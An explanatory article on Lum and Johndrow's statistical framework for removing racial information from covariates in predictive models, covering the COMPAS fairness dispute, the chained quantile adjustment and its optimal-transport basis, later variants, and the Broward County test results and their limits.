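# Lum and Johndrow's statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms

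## What problem did Lum and Johndrow set out to solve, and what had been tried before?

Courts, employers and lenders use statistical models to predict how people will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether an applicant will do well in a job. These models find patterns in the records of past cases and apply them to new ones. If the records reflect unequal treatment of racial groups, the predictions will too. In October 2016 the statisticians Kristian Lum and James Johndrow proposed a way to alter the records so that any model built from them makes predictions that are statistically independent of race, or of any other characteristic one wants to protect.

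Lum worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit organisation that applies statistics to human rights violations, and Johndrow worked in the statistics department at Stanford. By HRDAG's own account, the group began in 1991, when Patrick Ball started building databases for human rights organisations in El Salvador, and part of its work is estimating events missing from the data. The group later evaluated American predictive policing and pre-trial risk tools and, according to Amstat News' *HRDAG Answers Human Rights Questions on Large Scale*, found that they perpetuate unfairness already present in police data. Lum and Johndrow's work on fair prediction exists in three versions. *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* is a short preprint dated 27 October 2016. Johndrow and Lum's *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, a longer preprint, followed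 in March 2017. The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published the final version under the same title as the second preprint (Johndrow and Lum, 2019).

### What arrest records measure

The 2016 paper starts from drug arrests. Public health officials estimate that Black and white Americans use drugs at roughly the same rate, yet police arrest Black users at several times the rate of white users. A model trained on arrests to predict drug use therefore reflects both who uses drugs and whom the police catch. The arrest data can't separate the two, so the model may predict arrests very well and still be wrong about who uses drugs.

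Recidivism, or re-offending after release, raises the same difficulty. Nobody observes re-offending directly, so researchers use re-arrest instead, which in this work means a new arrest within two years of release. In the 2019 article, Johndrow and Lum cite studies in which police disproportionately stopped and searched African Americans, on foot and in cars, and others in which African Americans were more likely to end up in prison even after the researchers controlled for criminal behaviour. They rely on these outside studies as evidence of bias because a racial gap in re-arrest within a single dataset could reflect a real difference in offending.

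If the true rates of offending were known, researchers could correct the arrest data by giving some records more weight than others. The drug example is clear because there is an outside estimate of drug use. Johndrow and Lum point out that such estimates are notoriously hard to get for crime in general, and that different methods often lead to opposite conclusions. The size of the bias is therefore unknown, and any remedy has to work without knowing it.

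### Why deleting race is not enough

Lum and a group of co-authors later complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in this field, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) attempted to put it in order, so a few terms need defining first. The *protected variable*, Z, is the characteristic that predictions should carry no information about, such as race. The *covariates*, X, are the information a model uses to predict, such as age or number of prior offences. The *outcome*, Y, is what the model predicts.

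The obvious remedy is to delete Z and train the model on X alone. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness", and it was common practice. The 2017 preprint quotes a press release for a recidivism model whose developers left race out because "we do not want to punish people longer because of their race."

A model trained without race can still predict different risks for Black and white people if another variable acts as a proxy for race. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white residents, 10 percent of each group uses drugs. The north is home to 800 Black and 200 white residents, and the south to 200 Black and 800 white residents. Police patrol the north heavily and arrest 30 percent of the drug users there in a year, compared with 10 percent in the south. A model trained on district alone would correctly predict a 3 percent chance of a drug arrest for residents of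 the north and a 1 percent chance for residents of the south. But its average predicted risk would be 2.6 percent for Black residents and 1.4 percent for white residents, even though both groups use drugs at the same rate.

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call this the redlining effect. They also tried deleting the covariates most strongly correlated with the protected variable, but only as a baseline for judging better methods. Doing this with criminal records would leave very little to predict from. All six covariates that Johndrow and Lum used from Broward County, Florida, depended on race.

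### The COMPAS dispute

The question of what would make a model fair, if deleting race does not, had become a public dispute a few months before the 2016 paper appeared. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in *Machine Bias* that courts use risk scores to inform decisions about who goes free, from setting bond amounts onwards. It investigated one of these tools, COMPAS, which the company Northpointe sold and Broward County used mainly for pre-trial release. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Northpointe reported an AUC of 0.70 on the Broward data. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person who was re-arrested above a random person who was not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

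In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters counted any score above 4 as higher risk and checked the scores of 7,214 defendants against re-arrests over the next two years. They calculated the *false positive rate*, which is the share of people with no re-arrest whom the tool had labelled higher risk. The rate was 45 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488), though Johndrow and Lum print the second figure as 24. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased.

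Northpointe replied that this was the wrong measure. It preferred the *positive predictive value*, the share of people labelled high risk who are re-arrested. In ProPublica's own tables, this is 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, so by this measure a high-risk label means about the same thing for both groups. Northpointe said the gap in false positives came entirely from different underlying rates of recidivism.

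Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote down the equation that ties the quantities together:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is a group's re-arrest rate, FPR the false positive rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FNR the false negative rate, the share of re-arrested people whom the tool had labelled low risk. If p differs between two groups, an imperfect tool with equal predictive values for both cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. In the Broward data p was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so a tool with a predictive value of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent in both groups would have false positive rates of about 45 and 28 percent. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently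 reached a similar result.

The re-arrest rates and predictive values above are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data file, which raised the overall re-arrest rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. The error barely changes the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main comparison still holds.

Lum and Johndrow object to both ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards because each checks predictions against re-arrest, and so assumes that re-arrest is a fair measure of re-offending. Suppose a tool predicted every drug arrest in the invented town perfectly. Its false positive rate would be zero in both groups and its predictive value 100 percent, so it would meet both standards. Yet it would flag 26 out of 1,000 Black residents and 14 out of 1,000 white residents, even though the two groups behave identically.

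Lum and Johndrow chose *demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, which does not depend on the recorded outcome. It requires the prediction Ŷ to be statistically independent of the protected variable Z (Ŷ ⊥ Z), so the same share of each group falls above any given risk level. They argue that, without a trustworthy benchmark, it is most reasonable to assume that average criminality does not vary by race. They present this as an assumption, and other researchers reject demographic parity for this use.

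Researchers were far from agreeing on a definition of fairness. Chouldechova's paper appeared in the same month as Lum and Johndrow's, as did two others that proposed their own definitions. Moritz Hardt and colleagues wanted equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, while Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues wanted equal rates of misclassification. All three papers compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which Lum and Johndrow thought unsafe when the outcome is re-arrest.

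### Earlier ways of reaching demographic parity

Computer scientists had been working towards demographic parity, or something close to it, for several years. In *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders changed the outcomes in the training data, a procedure they called massaging. Their later paper works through an example with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women got the job, a gap of 40 percentage points. A preliminary model scores each applicant's chance of success. The procedure then relabels the rejected woman with the highest score (40 percent) as accepted and the accepted man with the lowest score (69 percent) as rejected. Three of five in each group now count as accepted, and the final model trains on the altered data. Choosing borderline cases keeps the loss of accuracy small.

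The covariates, however, are unchanged and still carry information about sex. Kamiran and Calders expected predictions from the cleaned data to be less discriminatory and confirmed this by experiment, but they could not guarantee it. The method also requires both the outcome and the protected variable to be binary. It repairs the data for only one outcome, so anyone who used the same covariates to predict something else would face the original problem again.

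Calders and Sicco Verwer followed in 2010 with *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*. Naive Bayes is a simple model that treats the covariates as unrelated once the outcome is known. The paper gives three ways to modify it so that its classifications are independent of the protected variable. Johndrow and Lum note that these methods also require both the protected variable and the outcome to be binary, which excludes a variable like race as Broward County records it, with six categories.

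The closest forerunner is *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues. They began with a rule of thumb from American employment law, under which there is disparate impact if a minority's selection rate is no more than 80 percent of the majority's. They reasoned that if nobody can work out a person's group from the covariates, no model that uses those covariates can treat the groups very differently. So they repaired the covariates and left the outcomes unchanged.

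To repair the data, Feldman and colleagues find each person's quantile within his or her own group, meaning the share of the group with values at or below that person's. They then replace the person's value with the value at the same quantile of a common "median" distribution that lies between the groups' distributions. In their made-up example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution averages 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. The repair preserves the order within each group and removes the difference between the groups. Users who fear losing too much accuracy can move the scores only part of the way toward the common distribution.

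This was a real advance, since one repaired file could serve any model, but the 2017 preprint describes several gaps. The method computes ranks directly from the data, so it needs plenty of people in every group, and it cannot protect a continuous variable such as income unless someone first divides it into bands. It also fails on covariates with few values. If a covariate is yes or no, every "yes" in a group has the same rank, so all of them move to the same new value, as do all the "no"s, and the covariate remains as closely tied to race as before. In their experiments, Feldman and colleagues dropped covariates whose categories have no natural order.

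The remaining gap concerns several covariates at once. Feldman and colleagues repair each one separately, which gives *pairwise independence*, meaning that each adjusted covariate, taken alone, gives no information about the protected variable. For demographic parity to hold for every possible model, the adjusted covariates must also give no information when taken together. This is *joint independence*, which Johndrow and Lum call "mutual independence". Suppose two yes-or-no covariates are each "yes" for half of either group, but the two answers always match in one group and always differ in the other. Neither answer alone helps predict a person's group, but the two together identify it every time, and a flexible model would find that pattern. Johndrow and Lum acknowledge that separate repairs had worked well on the datasets Feldman and colleagues tried, but nothing guaranteed that they would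 work on other datasets.

Lum and Johndrow presented their proposal as a generalisation of this method. Instead of counting ranks within each group, they estimate each covariate's distribution with a regression model suited to the data. This lets them adjust counts and yes-or-no covariates, and protect continuous variables or several variables at once. Where a group is very small, an analyst can use a Bayesian hierarchical model, which borrows information from the larger groups to make the estimate more stable. Lum and Johndrow also adjust the covariates in sequence, each conditional on the protected variable and on those already adjusted. This makes the adjusted covariates jointly independent of the protected variable, provided the regressions describe the data accurately.

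## How does the method remove information about race from data?

The goal is demographic parity (Ŷ ⊥ Z), which Johndrow and Lum make their formal definition of a fair prediction. They stress that "fair" is mathematical shorthand here, and that policymakers and ethicists must decide whether the condition suits a given case. Any model will meet it if the covariates are jointly independent of Z. If Black and white defendants have the same mix of covariates, then any rule based on those covariates gives both groups the same mix of predictions. In symbols, the distribution of predictions within a group is

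p(ŷ | z) = ∫ p(ŷ | x) p(x | z) dx

The model determines p(ŷ | x), the distribution of predictions ŷ given the input variables x, so race, z, can affect the predictions only through p(x | z), the distribution of the inputs given race. If the inputs are independent of race, so that p(x | z) = p(x), the predictions are also independent of race, whatever the model.

The method looks for adjusted data, W, that are independent of race, Z, and otherwise as close as possible to the original data, X. The second requirement is needed because giving everybody identical covariates would achieve independence but leave nothing to predict from.

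### Adjusting one covariate

For a single continuous covariate, the adjustment is

W = G⁻¹(F(X | Z))

F(x | z) is a person's quantile within their own group. G is a *target distribution*, the same for everybody, and G⁻¹ converts a quantile into a value. As in Feldman and colleagues' repair, each person keeps their quantile and gets the value at that quantile in the target distribution.

In the 2019 article's example, half the people have Z = 0 and half have Z = 1. The covariate X follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 4 + Z and variance 1, so group 0 averages 4 and group 1 averages 5. The target distribution is normal with mean 4.5 and variance 1. A person in group 1 with X = 6 is one standard deviation above the group's average, at the 0.84 quantile, so their value becomes 5.5, the same quantile of the target. In group 0, a value of 6 is two standard deviations above average,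 at the 0.98 quantile, and becomes 6.5. The adjustment lowers every value in group 1 by half a unit and raises every value in group 0 by the same amount. The adjusted covariate has a correlation of 0.89 with the original.

This works because quantiles are spread evenly within every group. A tenth of each group is in that group's bottom tenth, so knowing a person's quantile doesn't help predict their group.

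Lum and Johndrow get the quantiles from a regression. If X = α + βZ + ε, with normal errors of standard deviation σ, then F(x | z) = Φ((x − α − βz)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Z can also be a number, such as parental income.

### Covariates with few values

Many people have the same value for yes-or-no covariates and counts, so Johndrow and Lum change the formula to break ties at random. In their second example, a third of group 0 and two thirds of group 1 have a "yes", and the target distribution is half "yes". In group 1, the "no" answers take up the lowest third of the quantile scale and the "yes" answers the rest, so the method draws a random number between 1/3 and 1 for each person in that group with a "yes". In the target, everything up to 1/2 is a "no", so a draw of 0.4 changes the person's answer to "no", while a draw of 0.6 leaves it as "yes".

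In group 1, people with a "yes" draw a number between 1/3 and 1. A quarter of that range is below 1/2, so a quarter of their answers become "no". In group 0, people with a "no" draw a number between 0 and 2/3, and the quarter who land above 1/2 become "yes". If each group has 300 people, 50 answers change in each, and both groups end up with 150 "yes" and 150 "no" answers.

The method randomly selects whose answers to change, so two people of the same race with identical records can end up with different adjusted records and different predictions. To limit this, Johndrow and Lum create 50 adjusted datasets and average each person's predictions over all of them. Researchers commonly use ten datasets in multiple imputation, a similar technique for filling in missing data.

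Although each adjusted dataset is independent of race, a person's average prediction over many datasets still depends on their original answer and group. Suppose a model predicts 1 for an adjusted "yes" and 0 for an adjusted "no". In group 0, people who originally had a "yes" average 1, and those who had a "no" average 0.25. In group 1, the averages are 0.75 and 0. Both groups have an overall mean of 0.5. But if anyone above 0.5 counts as high risk, a third of group 0 and two thirds of group 1 get that label, which is exactly the original gap. This is an extreme case, because the model has only one yes-or-no covariate. Continuous covariates don't have this problem because they need no random draw.

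### Adjusting several covariates in a chain

Adjusting each variable separately would not remove the information about race from the earlier pair of yes-or-no answers, which match in one group and differ in the other. Each answer alone is equally likely to be yes or no in both groups, so neither would change.

The chained adjustment uses these formulas instead:

W₁ = G₁⁻¹(F(X₁ | Z))

W₂ = G₂⁻¹(F(X₂ | Z, W₁))

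Wⱼ = Gⱼ⁻¹(F(Xⱼ | Z, W₁, …, Wⱼ₋₁))

In the coin example, the first answer stays the same. A person's group and first answer determine the second answer, so the second answer takes up the whole quantile scale from 0 to 1, and the random draw replaces it with a fresh coin flip. The adjusted answers match half the time in both groups and reveal nothing about a person's group. The method keeps none of the original second answer because that answer held no information beyond the group and the first answer. Johndrow and Lum informally describe an adjusted covariate as the part of the original that Z and the already adjusted covariates cannot predict.

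The proof of joint independence takes two lines. By the ordinary rules of probability,

p(W | Z) = p(W₁ | Z) × p(W₂ | Z, W₁) × … × p(Wₚ | Z, W₁, …, Wₚ₋₁)

Each adjustment makes Wⱼ independent of everything behind the bar, so the product reduces to

p(W | Z) = p(W₁) × p(W₂) × … × p(Wₚ)

Z no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the adjusted covariates taken together give no information about it.

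For the Broward County data, the method adjusted age first, then adult prior offences, three counts of juvenile offences, and finally sex. The last regression therefore predicted sex from race and the five adjusted covariates. Johndrow and Lum put the covariates with the most complicated distributions first because this made it easier to fit rich models to them. Any order makes the adjusted data independent of race, but when two covariates overlap, only the earlier one keeps the information they share.

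The chain also makes the data harder to interpret. Separate adjustment turns a count of prior arrests into a race-adjusted count, which is easy to explain. In the chain, the adjusted count measures how high a person's count is for somebody of their race and adjusted age. Johndrow and Lum accept that some users may prefer separate adjustments for this reason.

### The target, and how little the data need to change

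The choice of target distribution, G, matters less than the conditional distributions. Changing G stretches or squeezes the scale of the adjusted values but keeps their order, provided G has enough distinct values. A model that uses only the order, such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees), therefore gives the same predictions. Analysts often rescale their covariates anyway. Johndrow and Lum suggest using each covariate's overall distribution in the original data as G, so that users still see a realistic spread of ages and offences.

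They justify matching quantiles by *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. The cost here is the distance between a person's original and adjusted values, raised to some power q of at least 1. For one covariate, matching quantiles achieves the lowest possible cost of turning a distribution F into G:

∫ |F⁻¹(p) − G⁻¹(p)|^q dp, for p from 0 to 1

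In the normal example, everyone's value shifts by 0.5, which is the smallest average shift that reaches the target. Small shifts are desirable because small changes in the covariates cause only small changes in a linear model's predictions.

This proof covers only one covariate. Even if each step in the chain changes its covariate as little as possible, the chain may not minimize the total change, and Johndrow and Lum can support it only with good results in practice. For continuous covariates, the chain is an example of a Knothe–Rosenblatt map, and *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) explains in what sense such a map is optimal. It is the limit of the joint plan that minimizes the total weighted change, as the weight on changes to each covariate becomes infinitely larger than the weight on changes to the next. An analyst who puts age first therefore gives preserving age priority over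 preserving the covariates that follow.

Even in that sense, the map is optimal only for reaching the chain's own target, which is stricter than demographic parity requires. The product formula makes the adjusted covariates independent of each other as well as of race. Suppose two yes-or-no answers are each split evenly and match 90 percent of the time in both racial groups. The pair carries no information about race, so neither answer needs adjusting. The chain would still change the second answer for 40 percent of people, so that the two match only half the time. If a mismatch helped to predict re-arrest, most of that information would be lost.

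Badly estimated conditional distributions also leave traces of race in the data. Suppose group 1 in the normal example were more spread out than group 0, but the regression assumed the same spread for both. The adjusted averages would match, but group 1 would still have more people at both extremes, and a model could label more of them high risk. Johndrow and Lum therefore advise analysts to build each regression carefully, check its fit, and avoid automating the process. They expect most applications to have few enough covariates for this to be practical.

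### Who sees race, and when

Johndrow and Lum propose that whoever holds the original records adjust them and release only the adjusted datasets to developers, who would never see any individual's race. The developers would choose a model and send it to the agency that runs the risk assessments. When police arrest someone new, the agency would apply the same adjustments to that person's covariates before entering them into the model.

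The adjustments require Z, so the agency must know each new person's race. In the normal example, two people with the same value of 6 would enter the model as 5.5 and 6.5 because they belong to different groups. Whether this is acceptable is a legal and moral question.

The arrangement lets several organisations work from the same files with whatever models they like. Johndrow and Lum also argue that it prevents developers from deliberately disadvantaging a group, since they cannot infer who belongs to it. This claim is slightly too strong, because the files also record re-arrest, which varies by race. But whether a new person will be re-arrested is not yet known, so the model cannot use that information and its predictions remain independent of race.

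Calling the same top percentage of each group high risk would be a simpler way to equalise the labels, but Johndrow and Lum argue that it fails for a continuous protected variable. Protecting parental income in college admissions, for instance, would require dividing it into bands, which would unfairly disadvantage applicants near the edge of a band. With several protected variables, some combinations might also include too few people. For their own method, they recommend testing for independence regularly and refitting the adjustments when independence no longer holds. The relationships among the covariates and race are likely to change over time, perhaps because of the tool itself.

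### Later versions of the chain

Other researchers have since developed step-by-step adjustments that preserve the relationships among covariates. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, work from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. In one example, about loan repayment, they find a woman's quantile for education among women and give her the education level at that quantile among men. They then find her salary quantile among women with her original education and give her the salary at that quantile among men with her new education.

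The target for salary is men's salary given education, so the method preserves the link between education and salary. In the example where answers match 90 percent of the time, the method would change nothing. Users can exempt a covariate if they consider its link to the protected variable legitimate. If they exempt nothing, the method gives demographic parity, provided the graph is correct and the distributions are estimated well. Demographic parity holds even if the women would not have had the adjusted records as men.

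Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, connected this approach to optimal transport. Their method conditions each covariate only on its direct causes. In a German credit dataset with seven covariates, the last step conditions on four of the others, where a full chain would condition on all six. Conditioning on fewer covariates makes the distributions easier to estimate, but someone has to supply the causal graph, and the results depend on it. In a simulated example, a person in group 0 had a score of 18 percent. The equivalent person in group 1 scored 61 percent if the first covariate influenced the second, and 56 percent if the influence ran the other way. The method measures unfairness to individuals, and the paper leaves its use for repairing training data to future work.

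Categories with no natural order, such as the purpose of a loan, are hard to handle with any method based on quantiles. In *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals using Compositional Data*, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025) replace the category with a set of probabilities estimated from the person's other covariates. For example, one applicant's equipment loan became 76 percent equipment, 9 percent car and 15 percent other. They then transport the probabilities, so they don't need to put the categories in an arbitrary order.

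In *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026) present the newest version, which handles numbers and categories together. They prove that, under certain conditions, the estimated adjustments approach the true ones as the data grow. They adjust categories without random draws, so they don't need to average over many datasets. They tried the method on the COMPAS data, but their purpose was to work out how much each covariate contributes to the differences between racial groups.

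Other methods transform all the covariates at once instead of in sequence. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) presents a single optimal transport map that does this as representative of methods that adjust data before training. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) maps each group to a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of the groups' distributions, and uses a smooth approximation to extend the map to people not in the original data. A joint map does not require an order for the covariates, but Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic consider such maps hard to interpret.

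Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, went back to adjusting each variable separately. They wanted to assign unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes independently of protected characteristics. They kept Johndrow and Lum's one-variable formula and random draw but dropped the chain, because its conditional distributions are "very hard to estimate in practice without relying on strong assumptions", and accepted only pairwise independence.

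Bearth and colleagues also convert the finished decision rule back into the original units, which gives each group a different cut-off. In the normal example, a rule that divides people at the 0.84 quantile would divide group 0 at a value of 5 and group 1 at 6.

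## What happened when the method was tested?

Johndrow and Lum first tested the method on simulated data. They generated 10,000 cases, split about equally between two groups, with one continuous and one yes-or-no covariate. Both covariates and the outcome depended on the group. They then predicted the outcome by linear regression, leaving out the group, from three versions of the covariates. With the original covariates, the two groups' predictions were far apart. Adjusting each covariate separately narrowed the gap, but group 1 still had many more high predictions. After the chained adjustment, the two distributions were nearly indistinguishable. An earlier simulation in the 2017 preprint, with a count instead of the yes-or-no covariate, produced the same ranking of the three versions.

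### The Broward County test

The main test used the records that ProPublica had collected in Broward County. Race was the protected variable and re-arrest within two years the outcome. Johndrow and Lum adjusted the six covariates with a different model for each kind of data:

| Step | Covariate | Model of its distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age | Observed ages within each racial group |
| 2 | Adult prior offences | Zero-inflated negative binomial regression |
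| 3 | Other juvenile offences | Zero-inflated negative binomial regression |
| 4 | Juvenile felonies | Zero-inflated Poisson regression |
| 5 | Juvenile misdemeanours | Zero-inflated Poisson regression |
| 6 | Sex | Logistic regression |

Poisson regression is the standard model for counts, and the negative binomial version allows the counts to vary more widely. A "zero-inflated" model allows for extra zero counts, which suits offence records. In the later regressions, Johndrow and Lum entered adjusted age and adjusted prior offences both as numbers and in bands, so that their effects did not have to follow a straight line.

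The 2016 paper handled age with a linear regression, which lets the average age differ by race but assumes that ages are spread around the average in the same way in every group. The later versions drop that assumption by ranking ages within each racial group, as Feldman and colleagues did, although this is less reliable for small groups.

Johndrow and Lum trained a random forest on each of the 50 adjusted datasets and averaged the predictions. For comparison, they trained another forest on the original covariates without race.

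Lum and Johndrow checked the adjusted data in two ways. If a regression fits well, people's estimated quantiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 within each racial group. In 2016, they tested this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between an observed distribution and the expected one. One covariate failed, but they call it "priors_juv_count", which is not in their list of covariates, so it is unclear which regression fitted badly. In later versions, they replace the test with plots and judge the quantiles to be approximately even for all six covariates.

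The second check, which Johndrow and Lum added in 2017, used Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). They calculated it for every pair of variables, and in most cases it fell to nearly zero after the adjustment. But a check on pairs can't detect two covariates that reveal race only in combination, which is the pattern that the chain is supposed to remove. Johndrow and Lum do not report a more direct test, such as training a flexible model to predict race from all the adjusted covariates together.

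A random forest trained on the original data gave many more Black defendants than others a risk above 50 percent, even though it had no access to race. After the data were adjusted, the distributions of predicted risk were almost identical across racial groups. Logistic regression gave similar results.

### How much accuracy the adjustment cost

Lum and Johndrow expected the adjustment to reduce accuracy, because race is correlated with re-arrest and removing information about one removes some information about the other. But in the 2016 paper, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72. In both later versions, it fell from 0.72 to 0.71. Johndrow and Lum do not comment on the reversal. They may have swapped the two figures in 2016, or the new model for age may have changed the result.

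These figures are all slightly above the 0.70 that Northpointe reported for COMPAS, which uses a questionnaire of more than 130 questions. Six facts about a person therefore predicted re-arrest about as well as a much longer assessment. The comparison is rough because the forest was trained on Broward County's own records, while the data behind COMPAS are proprietary.

Johndrow and Lum also adjusted each covariate separately and found that accuracy did not differ substantially from the chain's. They do not show how the resulting predictions varied by race, so only the simulations demonstrate that the chain removes more dependence than separate adjustments do. The simpler method might have been enough in Broward County.

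### Who was affected

The AUC can stay almost constant even when results change greatly for particular groups. To look for such changes, Johndrow and Lum labelled everyone with a predicted risk above 50 percent as high risk and compared the labels with actual re-arrests. The table gives their 2019 figures, in percent, before and after the adjustment.

| Measure | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
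| Labelled high risk | 47 → 40 | 25 → 39 | 27 → 42 |
| False positive rate | 28 → 23 | 14 → 28 | 15 → 28 |
| Re-arrested, among those labelled high risk | 71 → 73 | 64 → 54 | 65 → 58 |
| Not re-arrested, among those labelled low risk | 64 → 62 | 70 → 72 | 74 → 79 |
| Correct labels overall | 67 → 66 | 69 → 65 | 72 → 70 |

The share of defendants labelled high risk became nearly equal across groups, mostly because it rose for white and Hispanic defendants. ProPublica's file has 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. If the same changes applied to all of them, about 260 fewer Black defendants and 340 more white defendants would be labelled high risk. Among defendants who were not re-arrested, about 110 fewer Black defendants and 220 more white defendants would be labelled high risk.

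Before the adjustment, Black defendants who were not re-arrested were twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk label. Afterwards they were somewhat less likely to get one, so the gap in false positive rates shrank and changed direction. Johndrow and Lum point to the smaller gap as evidence that their method need not make a model less fair by every other standard. By Northpointe's standard, however, the model became less fair. After the adjustment, Black defendants with a high-risk label had a 73 percent chance of re-arrest, compared with 54 percent for white defendants, and the gap between the two groups grew from 7 points to 19.

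Overall accuracy changed little because the gains and losses within each group partly offset each other. Accuracy is the share of people the model correctly labels high risk plus the share it correctly labels low risk. Among Black defendants, the share correctly labeled high risk fell by 4 points and the share correctly labeled low risk rose by 3, so accuracy fell by 1 point. Among white defendants, the high-risk share rose by 5 points and the low-risk share fell by 9, so accuracy fell by 4 points.

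These figures are less firm than the AUC. The 2017 preprint describes the same regressions, 50 datasets and cut-off, and reports the same AUCs. But among white defendants labelled high-risk, the share who were re-arrested fell only from 67 to 63 percent in the preprint, rather than from 64 to 54, and overall accuracy for white defendants did not fall. Johndrow and Lum give no margins of error for either set of figures and do not explain the difference.

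According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, ProPublica's file mistakenly included people whom COMPAS scored after 1 April 2014 only if they were re-arrested, which added 998 people to the data. Johndrow and Lum appear to have used this uncorrected file. In their test data, about 53 percent of Black defendants and 38 percent of white defendants were re-arrested. These rates are close to ProPublica's and well above the corrected rates of 43 and 30 percent. A forest trained on too many re-arrests predicts risks that are too high. With corrected data, fewer people would probably cross the 50 percent line, and every row of the table could change.

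Johndrow and Lum suggest, but did not test, a partial adjustment for users who find the shift in labels too large. An analyst could adjust only the covariates that depend on potentially biased decisions, such as the number of previous arrests, and leave age unadjusted.

### A faster method for many covariates

The chain needs a separate regression for every covariate, and someone has to check each one. In *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling*, Aliverti, Lum and colleagues (2018) considered this burdensome even for 64 covariates. The group, which included Johndrow, wanted a method that could handle thousands. In one application, they aimed to remove any trace of which scanner had been used from brain scans with 2,278 measurements per person.

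Their method treats the data as a matrix X, with a row for each person and a column for each covariate. A singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, approximates this matrix with a small number k of composite scores per person, each a weighted sum of the covariates. The method then runs a linear regression of each score on the protected variable, subtracts the part that the regression predicts, and rebuilds the covariates from the rest:

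X̃ = (I − P_Z) V_k Σ_k U_kᵀ

V_k Σ_k contains the composite scores, U_k contains the weights that convert them back into covariates, and I − P_Z removes the part of each score that Z predicts. Aliverti and colleagues prove that no other matrix built from k scores and uncorrelated with Z has a smaller total squared difference from the original data. Johndrow and Lum had no such proof for the chain.

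The guarantee of fairness is weaker, however, because removing the correlation with race gives every group the same average but not necessarily the same distribution. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of another are men, and the data record a man as 1 and a woman as 0. Subtracting each group's average gives both groups an average of zero. But men now have the value 0.2 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so a random forest could tell the groups apart perfectly. Feldman and colleagues' repair has the same problem with yes-or-no covariates.

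Aliverti and colleagues therefore focus on models that are linear in the covariates, such as logistic regression. To remove some of the non-linear dependence as well, they added interaction terms, which are products of covariates, before making the adjustment. These terms brought the Broward data to 64 covariates. The chain would not need to adjust the products separately, because if the original covariates are jointly independent of race after adjustment, so is anything calculated from them. The chain would therefore require less computation for Broward County than the 64 covariates suggest, though it would still require a lot of computation for the brain scans.

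Aliverti and colleagues tested their method on 50 random splits of the Broward data, each with 5,090 people for training and 1,697 for testing. They reduced race to two categories, white and non-white. For logistic regression, the AUC fell only from 0.712 to 0.708, and the gap between the two groups' predicted risks shrank substantially. For a random forest, the AUC fell from 0.712 to 0.642, and the share of correct labels dropped from 67 to 61 percent. They describe the result as almost a "free lunch", which is accurate for the logistic regression but not for the forest. They show predictions by race only for logistic regression, so it is unclear whether the forest became any fairer.

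In their repeated tests, each model's AUC typically varied by 0.01 or 0.02 from one random division of the data to another. The 0.01 difference that changed direction between the 2016 and 2017 versions could therefore easily be chance.

### What one county's arrest records can show

ProPublica's file became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Lum later co-wrote a critique of this practice, *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which argues that researchers should not use criminal justice data as a generic benchmark for new fairness methods. The paper does not single out Johndrow and Lum's work, which also treats re-arrest as a biased measure of re-offending, but several of its points limit what the Broward test can establish.

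The method removes dependence on race as recorded, and those records can be wrong. Bao and colleagues cite a study, also by Lum and co-authors, in which officers' racial labels were inconsistent for everyone except people they had designated as Black. The Broward file also treats Hispanic as a race, though it is usually considered an ethnicity. If many labels are wrong, the adjusted data may still depend on race even when they are independent of the labels.

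Apart from biased policing, the outcome has two problems that adjusting the covariates does not correct. Researchers can observe re-arrests only among people who are free, so bail and detention decisions determine who has a usable record. If those decisions differ by race, the people in the data are not representative of everyone who is arrested. The two-year period also includes arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, although Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide on release before trial.

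The critique by Bao and colleagues partly supports the method's treatment of criminal history. It quotes a former public defender in New Orleans who could infer little from a Black man's three past arrests, because police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things, but who took three arrests of a white man as a sign of something much more serious. Unlike a model trained on the raw counts, a method that ranks each person's record against others of the same race accounts for this difference.

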